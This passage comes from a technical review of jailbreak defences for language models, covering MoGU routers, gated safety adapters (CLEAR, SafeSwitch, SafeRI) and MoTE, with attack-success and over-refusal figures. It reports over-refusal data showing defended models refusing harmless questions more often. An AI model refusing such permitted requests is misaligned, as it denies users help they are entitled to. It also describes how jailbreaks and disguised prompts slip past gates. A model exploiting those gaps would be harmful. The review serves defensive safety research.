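| Glad and unwilling adapters | 4drL = 4,194,304 | 2drL = 2,097,152 |
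| Query and key adapters | none | 4drL = 4,194,304 |
| Total | 272,891,904 | 140,640,256 |

The counts in the first two rows halve because V2 has these parts in half as many layers. The query and key adapters add as many parameters as all the glad and unwilling adapters did in the first design, but this is still few compared with the routers. The total falls from 272.89 million to 140.64 million, or 48.5%.

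Routers still make up 95.5% of the parameters V2 adds. Each is as oversized as in the first design, so most of the saving comes from removing matrices that were far larger than necessary. Du and colleagues do use narrower routers, with a width of 128, on models of about 3 billion parameters or fewer. V2 adds 6.56 million parameters to the smallest of these, a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion. They report that building V2 takes under 30 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model, and they ran all their experiments on a single A100 graphics processor.

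### Testing the design piece by piece

Du and colleagues trained versions of V2 that each lacked one component, and versions with routers in only the first or only the second half of the layers. The table gives each version's ASR, averaged over the same seven kinds of harmful prompt as in the 2024 ablation. For comparison, it also includes the first MoGU, which they measured again.

| Version | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Falcon | Mistral | Qwen2 |
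|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MoGU | 0.43% | 2.36% | 10.70% | 17.65% | 5.21% |
| Routers in first half, model frozen | 1.42% | 12.69% | 50.14% | 31.98% | 9.02% |
| Routers in second half, model frozen | 0.78% | 5.14% | 9.10% | 23.68% | 8.06% |
| Full MoGU V2 | 0.64% | 2.79% | 6.56% | 8.29% | 2.21% |
| V2 without the contrastive term | 0.49% | 5.00% | 16.74% | 7.71% | 4.14% |
| V2 without the weight penalty | 1.21% | 21.78% | 13.05% | 9.43% | 4.91% |

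The comparison of early and late layers appears to exclude the query and key adapters, because its late-layer figures are identical to those for V2 without joint training. Routers in late layers beat routers in early layers on all five models. The gap is large on Falcon, where early-layer routers lowered ASR only from 61.77% to 50.14%, but less than one percentage point on Llama 2 and Qwen2.

Judging by the first and third rows, the early routers seem less redundant than Du and colleagues suggest. Keeping only the late routers, with the model still frozen, raised ASR on four of the five models, including by six points on Mistral. Training the query and key adapters then lowered it on all five. V2 does better than the first design on Falcon, Mistral and Qwen2, and slightly worse on Llama 2 and Vicuna. These figures suggest that joint training made the system safer, while moving the routers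 mainly made it smaller.

In their discussion of the ablation, Du and colleagues say that the contrastive term mattered most for Vicuna and the weight penalty mattered most for Falcon, but their figures show the reverse. On Vicuna, removing the weight penalty raised ASR from 2.79% to 21.78%, while removing the contrastive term raised it only to 5.00%. On Falcon, the contrastive term mattered most. The two model names were probably swapped.

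They also write that removing any component made the models less safe, but ASR fell slightly on Llama 2 and Mistral without the contrastive term. One extra success among the 50 prompts of a single attack raises the seven-part average by 0.29 points, so the change is about one prompt on Llama 2 and two on Mistral. The term probably made no difference on either model.

The larger effects also differ between the two versions. In the 2024 ablation by Du and colleagues, removing the contrastive term quadrupled Vicuna's ASR and left Falcon's almost unchanged. In V2, removing it hurts Falcon badly and Vicuna much less. The weight penalty's effect is more consistent, since Vicuna depends on it heavily in both designs.

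All of these figures are attack success rates. V2 refuses fewer harmless prompts than the first MoGU on most models, but without refusal rates for the reduced versions, we can't tell whether the improvement comes from the new router placement or the joint training.

Du and colleagues looked for an explanation in the router weights. V2 gave more weight than the first design to the glad expert on harmless prompts and to the unwilling expert on jailbreaks. Part of this difference may come from averaging the weights over all layers that have routers. In the first design, these include the early layers, where the probes had more trouble separating the two kinds of request. Its average would be closer to the middle even if its late routers favored one expert as strongly as V2's.

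### Reasoning models

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 series write out their thinking between special markers before they answer. MoGU steers only the first five tokens, so on these models it steers the start of the thinking, not the answer. Du and colleagues therefore had to change the training responses. For harmless instructions they used R1's own reasoning, which begins in the style of "Okay, so I need to figure out", and discarded any refusals. For harmful instructions they tried two formats, one with an empty thinking section followed by "I'm sorry" and one with "I'm sorry" as the first words of the thinking section.

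The empty format came from research on making R1 safer without training. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) forced R1 models to begin with an empty, very short or very long thinking section. All three made the models safer than their normal reasoning did, and the empty section worked best. They attribute this to the model having no chance to reason its way to a harmful answer, so it falls back on its trained habit of refusing.

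The same paper also has evidence that favors refusing within the thinking. Jiang and colleagues judged the thinking and the answer separately on one set of harmful requests. Only 4% of the answers were unsafe when the thinking was safe, compared with 61% when the thinking was unsafe. A refusal at the start of the thinking might therefore carry through to the answer.

Du and colleagues found the second format better in all four of their comparisons, which used two R1 models distilled into Qwen:

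| Design and model | Refusal inside the thinking | Refusal after empty thinking |
|---|---|---|
| MoGU, 1.5 billion weights | 29.79% | 38.47% |
| MoGU, 7 billion weights | 16.64% | 50.73% |
| MoGU V2, 1.5 billion weights | 14.50% | 24.34% |
| MoGU V2, 7 billion weights | 5.00% | 5.75% |

With the empty format, the first MoGU more than doubled the larger model's ASR, which was 22.99% without any defence. One reason could be the five-token limit, since the markers that open and close an empty thinking section take at least two of the five tokens and leave three or fewer for the refusal before the unprotected base model takes over. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the empty section into the reply themselves, whereas a MoGU model has to learn to produce it.

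Phrase matching is also a weak test here, since a model could apologise in its thinking and then comply. For the format they adopted, Du and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the replies for harm from 1 to 5. V2 lowered the average rating from 3.94 to 1.71 on the smaller model and from 2.53 to 1.22 on the larger, so most of the refusals seem to be real.

Steering the start of a model's reasoning can make that reasoning worse. On 500 school-level math problems from the GSM8K test, the larger R1 model solved 90.4% on its own, 78.6% with the first MoGU (59 fewer problems) and 89.6% with V2 (four fewer). V2 did slightly worse than the first MoGU on the smaller model, which solved 84.8% on its own, 83.8% with the first MoGU and 83.0% with V2.

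A simpler way to steer the first few tokens is to use the same fixed opening for every request. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) compares its own method with two such openings: the empty thinking section and the eight-token prefix "Let's think about safety first", which still lets the model reason.

### Mixing in task data for fine-tuned models

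Developers often fine-tune a chat model for a particular task, and this can undo its safety training even when the data are harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews experiments in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B gave more harmful answers on average after training on ordinary instruction sets. In another experiment it reviews, training examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats weakened safety the most.

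Du and colleagues tested V2 as a repair for such models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B on 6,659 step-by-step reasoning examples and 10,000 general dialogues, then added V2. The 300 harmless instructions usually used for training are general, and a router trained only on those could start a reasoning answer in the wrong style, which the fine-tuned model would then have to continue. The researchers therefore replaced 150 of them with instructions from the new task.

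| Model | Training data for V2 | Task accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Mixed | 65.20% | 7.27% |
| Llama 2 | General only | 63.43% | 3.56% |
| Qwen2 | Mixed | 76.20% | 6.06% |
| Qwen2 | General only | 71.20% | 4.26% |

Mixing preserved more of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning, but it roughly doubled the ASR on Llama 2. Elsewhere, the paper gives Qwen2's accuracy with mixing as 75.20%, which would reduce the benefit from five points to four. Du and colleagues still recommend mixing because the purpose of fine-tuning is to improve task performance. A developer who puts safety first could reasonably choose not to mix. The result also shows that the router is sensitive to the harmless examples in its training set, since exchanging 150 of them changed both accuracy and safety.

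## Gating a single safety adapter, per prompt or per token

Later designs drop MoGU's glad expert and keep only a safety adapter. The base model answers by default, and a gate switches the adapter on when the request or the reply looks dangerous. Unlike MoGU, such a system can run the base model unmodified, and the developer no longer has to train and distribute an adapter that answers harmful requests. But a safety adapter can only add caution. If the base model already refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, the gate cannot correct that, and switching the adapter on makes a refusal more likely.

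Some papers suggest that a safety adapter doesn't need a gate. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that an always-on adapter trained on plain refusals made reasoning models as safe as full fine-tuning did, while keeping their reasoning close to its original level. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also argues that an adapter trained only on safety data can preserve general performance. *CLEAR* found a larger loss, with its always-on adapter lowering Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K math problems from 75.1% to 66.7%. The loss probably depends on the model and the safety data, and a gate matters most where the loss is large.

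### One decision before the reply

CLEAR decides once per prompt. In each layer it replaces the frozen matrix *W* of the query and value steps of attention with a gated version:

h′ = (W + g·ΔW)h

Here ΔW is the adapter's full correction, and the gate computes a strength *g* between 0 and 1 from the prompt. The same *g* applies to every adapted layer and every token in the prompt and reply, whereas MoGU computes 64 weights for each token it steers.

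The gate is CLEAR's two-layer probe. It reads hidden states from the prompt only, averages them over three middle and late layers, and ends in a sigmoid. In Gemma 2 2B, the averaged vector has 2,304 numbers, which the first layer of the probe reduces to 288 and the second to one score. Including the constant terms, this takes 2,304 × 288 + 288 + 288 + 1 = 664,129 parameters, which matches the gate's published size. Llama 3 8B has longer vectors, so its gate needs about 2.1 million. Both gates are far smaller than the router in the first MoGU, which has 268.7 million parameters. A network like the gate also normally has a non-linear step between its layers, which MoGU's router lacks.

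*SafeDepth* (2026) used a linear probe on each layer to measure how often a model detects harm in a prompt but still gives a harmful answer. This happened on 62 of 200 harmful prompts, judging by the probe at layer 20.

CLEAR learns from 261,559 examples in WildJailbreak, a public data set with four kinds of prompt: plain and disguised, harmful and harmless. The disguised harmless prompts are worded like jailbreaks but ask for nothing dangerous. MoGU trained on neither disguised kind. The gate's first loss is a weighted classification loss:

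L_gate = average over prompts of w · BCE(g, y)

The label *y* is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −ln(g) for a harmful prompt and −ln(1 − g) for a harmless one, so it is small when the score *g* is near the label. The weight *w* is larger for disguised prompts because the gate is most likely to misclassify them.

A classifier can have most answers right and still make a poor gate. If it gives harmful prompts 0.55 and harmless ones 0.45, a threshold at 0.5 separates them perfectly, but the adapter acts almost as strongly on both. CLEAR therefore adds a loss on pairs of prompts, one harmful (score g_u) and one harmless (score g_s):

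L_pair = max(0, m − (g_u − g_s))

The margin *m* is the smallest gap between the harmful and harmless scores that gives zero loss. Suppose the harmless prompt scores 0.3, the harmful one scores 0.6, and the margin is 0.5. The gap is 0.3, which is 0.2 short of the margin, so the loss is 0.2. Training can remove this loss by raising the harmful score to 0.8, lowering the harmless one to 0.1, or moving both. Widening the gap beyond 0.5 has no further effect on the loss. This loss depends only on the gap, so scores of 0.5 and 1.0 would also bring it to zero. The classification loss therefore has to push the harmless score toward 0.

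The training gives harder pairs more weight by multiplying each pair's loss by a softmax over β(g_s − g_u), where the constant β sets how strongly the hardest pairs dominate. If the harmless prompt in a second pair scores 0.7 and the harmful one 0.6, that pair is in the wrong order and its loss is 0.6. With β = 5, the softmax gives it a weight of 0.88 and the first pair 0.12, for a total loss of 0.55, where a plain average would give 0.40. However, the graphics processor handles only four prompts at a time. If pairs form only within such a group, each group has at most four pairs, and about one group in eight has none because all its prompts carry the same label.

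The adapter trains only on harmful prompts. Its target replies are refusals, redirections or general safety guidance, and the loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the size of ΔW. The penalty matters because the model applies the product g·ΔW. A large correction with a small *g* has the same effect on a harmful prompt as a small correction with a large *g*, but with the large correction, even a *g* of 0.05 on a recipe question would noticeably change the answer.

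The adapter never trains on harmless requests, so the system relies entirely on the gate to avoid over-refusal. When the gate gives a harmless prompt a high score, it activates an adapter trained only to refuse and redirect.

The gate's layers come after many of the adapted ones, so *g* isn't available when the model starts to process the prompt. CLEAR therefore runs the prompt twice, first with the adapter off to compute *g*, then with the adapter at that strength to write the reply. The gate's input always comes from the unmodified model. The extra computation grows with the length of the prompt but not with the length of the reply.

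### What the parts of the gate contribute

*CLEAR* compares four versions on Gemma 2 2B:

| Version | HarmBench ASR | Harmful XSTest prompts refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on adapter | 1.00% | 88.5% | 4.4% | 38.21% |
| Gate with classification loss only | 3.25% | 83.5% | 14.4% | 36.85% |
| Full CLEAR | 0.00% | 96.0% | 9.6% | 41.62% |
| CLEAR without the size penalty | 0.50% | 96.0% | 10.4% | 40.26% |

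A gate trained with only the classification loss did worse than no gate on all four measures. The pairwise loss is the most likely cause of the improvement in the full version, although the simplified version may also lack the extra weight on disguised prompts. The size penalty makes little difference, changing over-refusal by two prompts out of 250.

The GSM8K column also shows that the gate does not close fully on ordinary prompts. At *g* = 0, CLEAR would match the base model, which solves 46.47% of the problems. CLEAR scores five points lower, so the gate must give some arithmetic problems a score well above 0. A sigmoid also never reaches exactly 0, so every prompt receives at least a trace of the adapter.

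A second comparison varied the gate's inputs. Reading layers 12, 16 and 20 instead of layer 16 alone raised GSM8K accuracy from 34.42% to 41.93%, but also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 11.6% to 14.4%. With a small transformer as the gate, the same change raised refusals from 6.0% to 9.6%, although the accompanying discussion describes this as an improvement. The three-layer gate in the first pair seems to have the same design as full CLEAR in the table, yet it refused 14.4% of harmless prompts while full CLEAR refused 9.6%. This gap of 12 prompts between two near-identical systems is as large as most of the differences that the ablations are meant to explain.

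Training CLEAR on Llama 3 8B took 5 hours and 9 minutes on one processor, about as long as full fine-tuning and 56% longer than training an always-on adapter. CLEAR used less than half the memory of full fine-tuning.

### Gates that change only the output

CLEAR runs the prompt twice because its adapter modifies the layers that its gate reads. Two earlier designs avoid the second pass by leaving the layers their gates read unmodified.

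Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, describe a system built at Apple. A small side network reads the base model's hidden states and produces its own logits, the raw scores from which a model computes the probabilities of the next token. The system then mixes the two sets of logits:

z = λ·z_base + (1 − λ)·z_adapter

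At λ = 1 the base model acts alone. If a second side network labels the prompt safe, λ stays at 1. Otherwise the system lowers λ to a preset value, which can be 0. The base model's internal computation never changes, so the classifier, the base model and the adapter can share one pass, and the smallest version adds less than 2% to the computation.

Krishna and colleagues also tested how a gate affects a weak adapter, using Zephyr 7B, a model without explicit safety training. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, a test of replies to harmful requests. Without a gate, the small side network produced poor text at high strength. Its best setting lowered the harm score by only 45%, and the replies kept 91% of the base model's quality score. With the gate, they could run the same network at full strength, because its poor text affected only the prompts that the classifier flagged. The harm score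 fell by 93%, and the replies kept 98% of the base model's quality score. The experiment did not measure over-refusal.

SafeSwitch, the system that Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, propose, waits until the model has written three tokens. It then multiplies two probe scores:

p_unsafe = p_harmful × p_comply

The system multiplies the probability that the request is harmful by the probability that the model will comply. If a request is almost certainly harmful (0.9) but the model is likely to refuse it (0.3 for compliance), the product is 0.27 and the system changes nothing. If the probability of compliance is 0.8 instead, the product is 0.72, which exceeds the threshold of 0.5. The system then adds a trained correction to the output layer, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into logits, and the model moves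 toward a refusal with an explanation. The correction has less than 6% as many parameters as the model, which is still hundreds of millions.

The two probes read the model at different moments. The compliance probe improves once the model has begun to answer, because the first few words reveal where the reply is going. The harm probe gets sharply worse, since those words add noise to a question about the request. Han and colleagues therefore take the harm score before the reply and the compliance score after the third token. On Llama 3.1 8B the combination reached an F1 score above 90%, compared with above 85% for probes that read only the prompt. (F1 averages precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that raise an alarm.)

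Gating the refusal correction causes far less over-refusal than leaving it always on. On a set of harmless requests that look harmful, where higher scores mean fewer needless refusals, Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.5 without the correction, 36.5 with it always on, and 62.5 with the gate. The remaining loss comes from false alarms, including those on questions about historical events or violent games and films, and on innocent requests with sensitive wording. Ordinary models over-refuse much the same prompts. The probes also missed harmful requests hidden among harmless ones.

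### One decision per token

*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the gating decision at every token. The researchers designed it for vision-language models, which answer questions about images as well as text. They start with models that already refuse most harmful requests. They reason that the remaining failures appear only during the reply, because the same request can lead to a refusal in one attempt and harmful instructions in another.

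The recogniser is a single linear layer on top of the model's final hidden state. It has two outputs, safe and unsafe, and 8,194 parameters for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. At each step it uses the hidden state of the latest token to estimate the probability that the next step will make the reply harmful. If the probability exceeds 0.8, the gate opens fully. Unlike CLEAR, SafeRI does not apply the adapter at partial strength.

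The recogniser's score takes effect one token late. A single pass through the model produces both the hidden state that the recogniser scores and the logits for the next token, so the model has already computed that token without the adapter by the time the score is available. For the same reason, the base model always generates the first token of a reply.

When the recogniser crosses the threshold, the gate opens for the next eight tokens, and each new crossing restarts the count. If the recogniser crosses the threshold at step 10, the adapter acts on tokens 11 to 18. If it crosses again at step 14, the adapter acts through token 22. The base model takes over again after eight tokens without a crossing.

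An adapter that may have to act in the middle of a sentence needs training examples that change course partway through, because one trained on whole refusals would learn to begin with an apology rather than redirect a half-written answer. Ma and colleagues took harmful replies from SPA-VL, a public set of image questions, and used language-model agents to find the first point where each reply turns from safe to unsafe. They kept only the text before that point. A stronger model then wrote a short transition, such as "I should stop here", and a safe continuation. The adapter trains only on the transition and the continuation, with the interrupted answer as context. It has rank 16 and sits in the model's middle five layers.

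The recogniser is trained first and separately. In each interrupted answer, only the state at the boundary is labelled as a warning, and earlier states are labelled as ordinary. This trains the recogniser to raise its alarm at the point where the adapter is trained to take over. In training, the adapter writes its transition directly after the harmless part. In use, the one-step delay means the base model writes one more token first, the one at which the reply turns harmful. A single token seldom reveals anything harmful, but the adapter has to continue from a sentence that has already turned towards harmful content.

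Placing the boundary is also a judgment call. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are noisy because harmful content often emerges gradually. A boundary placed too early leads to unnecessary interventions, and one placed too late lets harmful text through.

### How well the recogniser works

Ma and colleagues tested whether the recogniser responds to the reply and not just to an alarming question. For each of a set of XSTest prompts, they wrote one reply opening that refuses or redirects and one that agrees to help. They counted an opening as flagged if any token in it crossed the 0.8 threshold. The recogniser had a precision of 0.885 and a recall of 0.920.

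This means that out of 100 pairs, it would flag 92 of the unsafe openings and about 12 of the safe ones. In ordinary use, far fewer than half of replies are unsafe, so a larger share of its alarms would be false. A long reply also gives the recogniser hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm. Because refusals and agreements use different words, the test doesn't rule out that the recogniser has only learned to detect agreement, in which case it would interrupt helpful answers to harmless questions.

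Ma and colleagues also checked what triggered the gate on two safety benchmarks. It was usually a plainly harmful request, which a gate that reads only the prompt could also have detected. They note that the benchmarks consist mainly of such requests. Depending on the model and benchmark, 3.87% to 7.95% of first activations were false alarms on harmless text.

They chose the threshold by trying five values on Qwen3.5-9B and comparing the average score on five benchmarks, four for safety and one for general ability, with that of the base model:

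| Threshold | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | −1.17 |
| 0.5 | −0.48 |
| 0.7 | −0.45 |
| 0.8 | +1.46 |
| 0.9 | +0.89 |

At a threshold of 0, the adapter acts on every token after the first, so it is almost always on. Results are worse than with no adapter at thresholds of 0, 0.5 and 0.7. The loss at 0.7 is small, and the largest gain comes at 0.8. Such a sharp change suggests that a developer would have to retune the threshold for each new model. The five benchmarks are also part of the main evaluation, so the main results probably overstate the benefit of the chosen threshold slightly.

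The test of the window is harder to interpret. The safety score averages five benchmarks, including XSTest, and the general score averages three.

| Window | Safety average | General average |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.56 | 67.85 |
| 4 tokens | 88.84 | 65.00 |
| 8 tokens | 88.88 | 67.64 |
| 12 tokens | 86.54 | 67.07 |

The four-token window has the lowest general score, although a shorter window means less intervention and should bring general ability closer to the base model's. The whole safety gain disappears at 12 tokens, when a longer window should bring safety closer to that of the always-on adapter, which scored 89.41. These differences are larger than the variation between repeated training runs, which was about 0.1 points in safety and 0.6 in general ability. Ma and colleagues suggest that short windows cut corrections off and long ones disturb replies that are already safe,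 but this doesn't explain why an adapter that never switches off is safer than one with a 12-token window.

The adapter's position matters less. Placing it in the first five layers raised the safety average by 1.71 points, compared with 2.32 points for the middle or last five. This agrees with the evidence from MoGU V2 that intervening in later layers works better.

### The cost of switching in the middle of a reply

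A model normally stores the attention results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Switching on an ordinary adapter partway through invalidates these stored results, because the adapter would have changed them. *Activated LoRA* (2025) describes an adapter that changes only the tokens after it is activated, so it can reuse the base model's stored results. By the paper's estimate, the work for the first new token then grows with the product of the number of stored tokens and the number of new ones, whereas with an ordinary adapter it grows with the square of their sum. With 2,000 stored tokens and 10 new ones, that is 20,000 units of work instead of about 4 million. Ma and colleagues cite this method but do not say whether SafeRI reuses stored results.

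On 20 harmful examples, the base model took 7.5 seconds per reply, SafeRI took 8.9, and the always-on adapter took 5.0 because its refusals were short. Multiplying time by speed in tokens per second gives about 246 tokens per reply for the base model and 183 for SafeRI, so SafeRI took 19% longer to write about a quarter less text.

Reading hidden states while the adapter is on creates another problem. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) kept a harm probe fixed while training LoRA adapters on the underlying model. Adapters trained on safety data disrupted the probe more than one trained on general data. The likely reason, according to the study, is that safety training shifts harmless prompts toward what the probe treats as harmful. SafeRI's recogniser was trained on the base model alone, but during a window it reads states that the adapter has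 altered. If the same shift occurs there, the recogniser would renew the window more often than necessary. CLEAR avoids this problem by running an extra pass with the adapter off.

### One expert per reasoning stage

A third group of designs has the model write out its reasoning and gives each stage its own adapter. In *Mixture of insighTful Experts (MoTE)* (Liu, Gou and colleagues, 2025), the stages are an analysis of the question, guidance on how to answer it, and the answer. When asked how to hurt someone with a bottle, the model first writes that the question assumes violence is acceptable, then writes a plan to suggest peaceful ways of settling a conflict, and then answers.

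MoTE has no learned router. The model writes a special marker at the start of each stage, and the marker determines which adapter is active. A fourth adapter, which all stages share, runs alongside. The layer's output is:

o = Wh + 0.5·E_stage h + 0.5·E_shared h

Here E_stage is the correction from the current stage's adapter and E_shared is the correction from the shared adapter. The adapters have rank 16 and act on every linear layer. The model can skip stages for easy questions. To prepare it for this, Liu and colleagues omit unnecessary stages from the training examples and randomly prevent later stages from seeing earlier ones.

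They tested the parts on an uncensored version of Vicuna 7B, using harmful and ordinary conversations from the public data set HH-RLHF. GPT-4 judged whether replies were harmless and rated their helpfulness from 1 to 10, and people checked its judgments.

| Version | Harmless replies | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.73% | 6.70 |
| Base model with the three stages as prompts, no training | 90.23% | 7.15 |
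| One ordinary adapter | 90.89% | 7.12 |
| Experts chosen separately for each token (best of two versions) | 92.89% | 7.30 |
| Full MoTE | 94.45% | 7.25 |
| MoTE without the shared adapter | 87.45% | 7.11 |

Most of the safety comes from the reasoning, since prompting alone nearly doubles the share of harmless replies. The specialised adapters add less than four points to what one ordinary adapter achieves on the same training data. Without the shared adapter, they do worse than the ordinary one, which suggests that the stages depend on common skills that separate adapters learn poorly. Choosing an expert per stage is safer than choosing one per token, although the per-token version is slightly more helpful.

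MoTE always keeps the shared adapter and one specialist active, so it never runs without an adapter. Its routing determines which kind of text the model writes, not whether the request needs a safety measure, so protection from over-refusal has to come from the analysis. Writing in the analysis that a question is about software gives the model a reason to answer it, but the analysis uses extra tokens, and a wrong one can mislead later stages.

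*Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes another design without an off state, and it shows why one is useful. Each adapter is trained on harmful answers from one category of harm. At each layer and token, a router picks two adapters and gives them weights that add up to 1, so it cannot turn them all off. The router learns from 800 safe and informative answers written by GPT-4. With 18 adapters, the share of harmful questions that Mistral 7B answered safely rose from 17.4% to 90.8%.

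As a control, Hashemzadeh and colleagues trained four adapters only on a fixed refusal and gave the router the same 800 answers. This model refused almost everything, probably because the router's weights must sum to 1, so it cannot turn refusal off when every adapter refuses. CLEAR and SafeRI also use adapters that lean toward refusal, but their gates can go to 0 or close to it. The version with harmful adapters shares MoGU's drawback, since it contains adapters trained to give harmful answers.

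### What each decision time can correct

| Design | When it decides | What it reads | Strength of the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | Once, before the reply | The prompt | Any value between 0 and 1 |
| SafeSwitch | Once, after three tokens | The prompt and the start of the reply | Off or on |
| SafeRI | At every token | The whole text so far | Off, or on for at least eight tokens |
| MoTE | At the start of each reasoning stage | A marker that the model writes | Always on, at half strength for each of two adapters |

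Per-prompt gating sets the adapter's strength before the reply begins, which protects the first word, a target of many jailbreaks. However, the score then stays fixed for the whole reply. If CLEAR's gate gives a disguised harmful request a score of 0.05, the adapter stays almost inactive however dangerous the answer becomes. A harmless request flagged by mistake also keeps its score throughout, but a moderate score such as 0.4 may alter the answer without causing a refusal.

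Deciding at every token whether to apply the adapter can catch a reply that starts innocently and then drifts, even when the request gave no sign of danger. But it cannot take back what the model has already written, so if the harmful part of an answer is a single number or a short command, the reader may have it before the adapter acts. Other systems hold text back or cut it off. The detector in *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each token before the user sees it, and *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) stops a reply once a set number of tokens look harmful. Neither replaces the blocked answer with a better one.

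A false alarm can also lead to a refusal even though the adapter is active for only eight tokens. If the adapter generates "I cannot continue with these instructions" in that window, the base model is likely to continue with a refusal. MoGU relies on the same effect when it steers only the first five tokens of a reply.

None of these gates is designed to correct refusals that come from the base model itself, so a gated safety adapter can at best avoid adding more. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, for instance, refused 48.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts on its own and 48.0% with CLEAR. MoGU's glad expert could in principle push a model that over-refuses toward answering.

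A simpler alternative is to return a fixed refusal whenever the detector fires. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) pushed a model's hidden states toward refusal when a harm detector fired, and this defended no better than a fixed refusal triggered by the same detector. Unlike a fixed refusal, an adapter can explain why it is refusing, offer something safer, or act at partial strength when the gate's score is borderline. But neither *CLEAR* nor Ma and colleagues compare their system with a fixed refusal triggered by their own gate, so it is unclear how much of the protection comes from the adapter and how much from the detector.

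## Over-refusal: what the measurements show

Claims that routing lowers over-refusal mix two comparisons. Some compare a routed model with the same model under another defence, such as SafeDecoding or an always-on adapter, and others compare it with the unmodified model. In published results, routed models often refuse fewer harmless requests than models with other defences. However, most routed models refuse more harmless requests than the unmodified model, and only a few refuse fewer.

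MoGU has a better chance of beating the unmodified model than a gated safety adapter does, because a safety adapter can only add caution.

### MoGU on ordinary questions

In 2024 Du and colleagues gave 800 harmless Just-Eval questions to three models and counted the replies that contained a stock refusal phrase.

| Defence | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.00% | 3.63% | 3.13% |
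| Input classifier | 20.13% | 10.50% | 10.13% |
| In-context defence (ICD) | 92.25% | 2.13% | 16.88% |
| SafeDecoding | 53.63% | 39.50% | 97.13% |
| MoGU | 16.50% | 2.05% | 4.88% |

On Llama 2, MoGU added 20 refusals to the base model's 112, while SafeDecoding added 317 and ICD added 626. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5, and its grades are consistent with these counts, averaging 3.87 both without a defence and with MoGU, 3.10 with SafeDecoding and 2.17 with ICD. The input classifier added between 49 and 56 refusals on every model. It takes only the question as input, so it flags the same harmless questions whichever model will answer them.

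ICD did well on over-refusal with Vicuna, but it also stopped few of the jailbreaks that worked on that model. Both results would be expected from a defence that hardly changes a model's behaviour.

MoGU's own refusal rate for Vicuna, 2.05%, is doubtful. It suggests that the routed model refused less often than the base model, but no whole number of refusals out of 800 questions gives 2.05%, since 16 give 2.00% and 17 give 2.13%. Every other rate in the table matches a whole number of questions. A misplaced decimal point would explain the mismatch, because 20.50% is exactly 164 questions. The quality grades also suggest a higher rate. MoGU lowered Vicuna's average grade from 3.89 to 3.68, about as much as the input classifier, which refused 10.5% of questions and lowered the grade to 3.66. ICD, which refused 2.13%, kept the grade at 3.85.

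Du and colleagues retested the original MoGU in 2025, alongside MoGU V2 and on more models. This time, the original refused 22.88% of the questions on Vicuna.

| Model | Base model | First MoGU | MoGU V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.88% | 21.38% | 14.00% |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.75% | 22.88% | 6.75% |
| Falcon 7B | 4.50% | 5.50% | 3.00% |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.13% | 31.00% | 10.50% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.50% | 2.75% | 4.25% |
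| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.38% | 9.75% | 8.25% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.13% | 17.88% | 7.38% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4.88% | 17.50% | 11.75% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.38% | 14.75% | 13.63% |
| R1-Qwen 1.5B | 1.75% | 1.75% | 1.88% |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 1.63% | 2.50% | 4.13% |

Refusal rates without a defense also differ between the two studies (Llama 2 refused 14.00% in the first and 17.88% in the second), so only comparisons within one study are reliable. Averaged over the eleven models, the base models refused 7.0% of ordinary questions. The first MoGU nearly doubled that rate to 13.4%, and V2 brought it back down to 7.8%.

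With V2, seven of the eleven models still refused more often than their base versions. The refusal rate more than doubled on Qwen2.5 3B and quadrupled on Phi-3.5-mini, two of the small models meant for phones and cars. It fell on Llama 2, Falcon and the two smallest Qwen2.5 models. Three of those four had base rates above 13%, while seven of the eight models with base rates below 7% refused more often. One would expect this if the glad expert removes refusals from models that refuse often, while the router's mistakes add refusals to models that rarely refuse.

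Fewer refusals did not always mean better replies. On the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, V2 refused fewer questions, but its average quality grade fell by about 0.2. Routing most clearly beat the base model on Llama 2, where the routed model refused 31 fewer questions and the grade rose from 4.12 to 4.14.

Du and colleagues found that V2 usually refused far less than SafeDecoding and ICD. SafeDecoding refused 47.88% of the questions on Llama 2, 41.25% on Vicuna and 96.13% on Falcon. ICD refused 93.88% on Llama 2 and 18.25% on Falcon. On Vicuna, though, ICD (4.13%) and a fine-tuning baseline (5.63%) refused less than V2 (6.75%).

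### Checking the phrase counts against the grades

In 2024, Du and colleagues used a list of ten refusal phrases, including "Sorry", "I cannot" and "I do not". A reply such as "I do not have personal preferences, but many people enjoy hiking" would count as a refusal.

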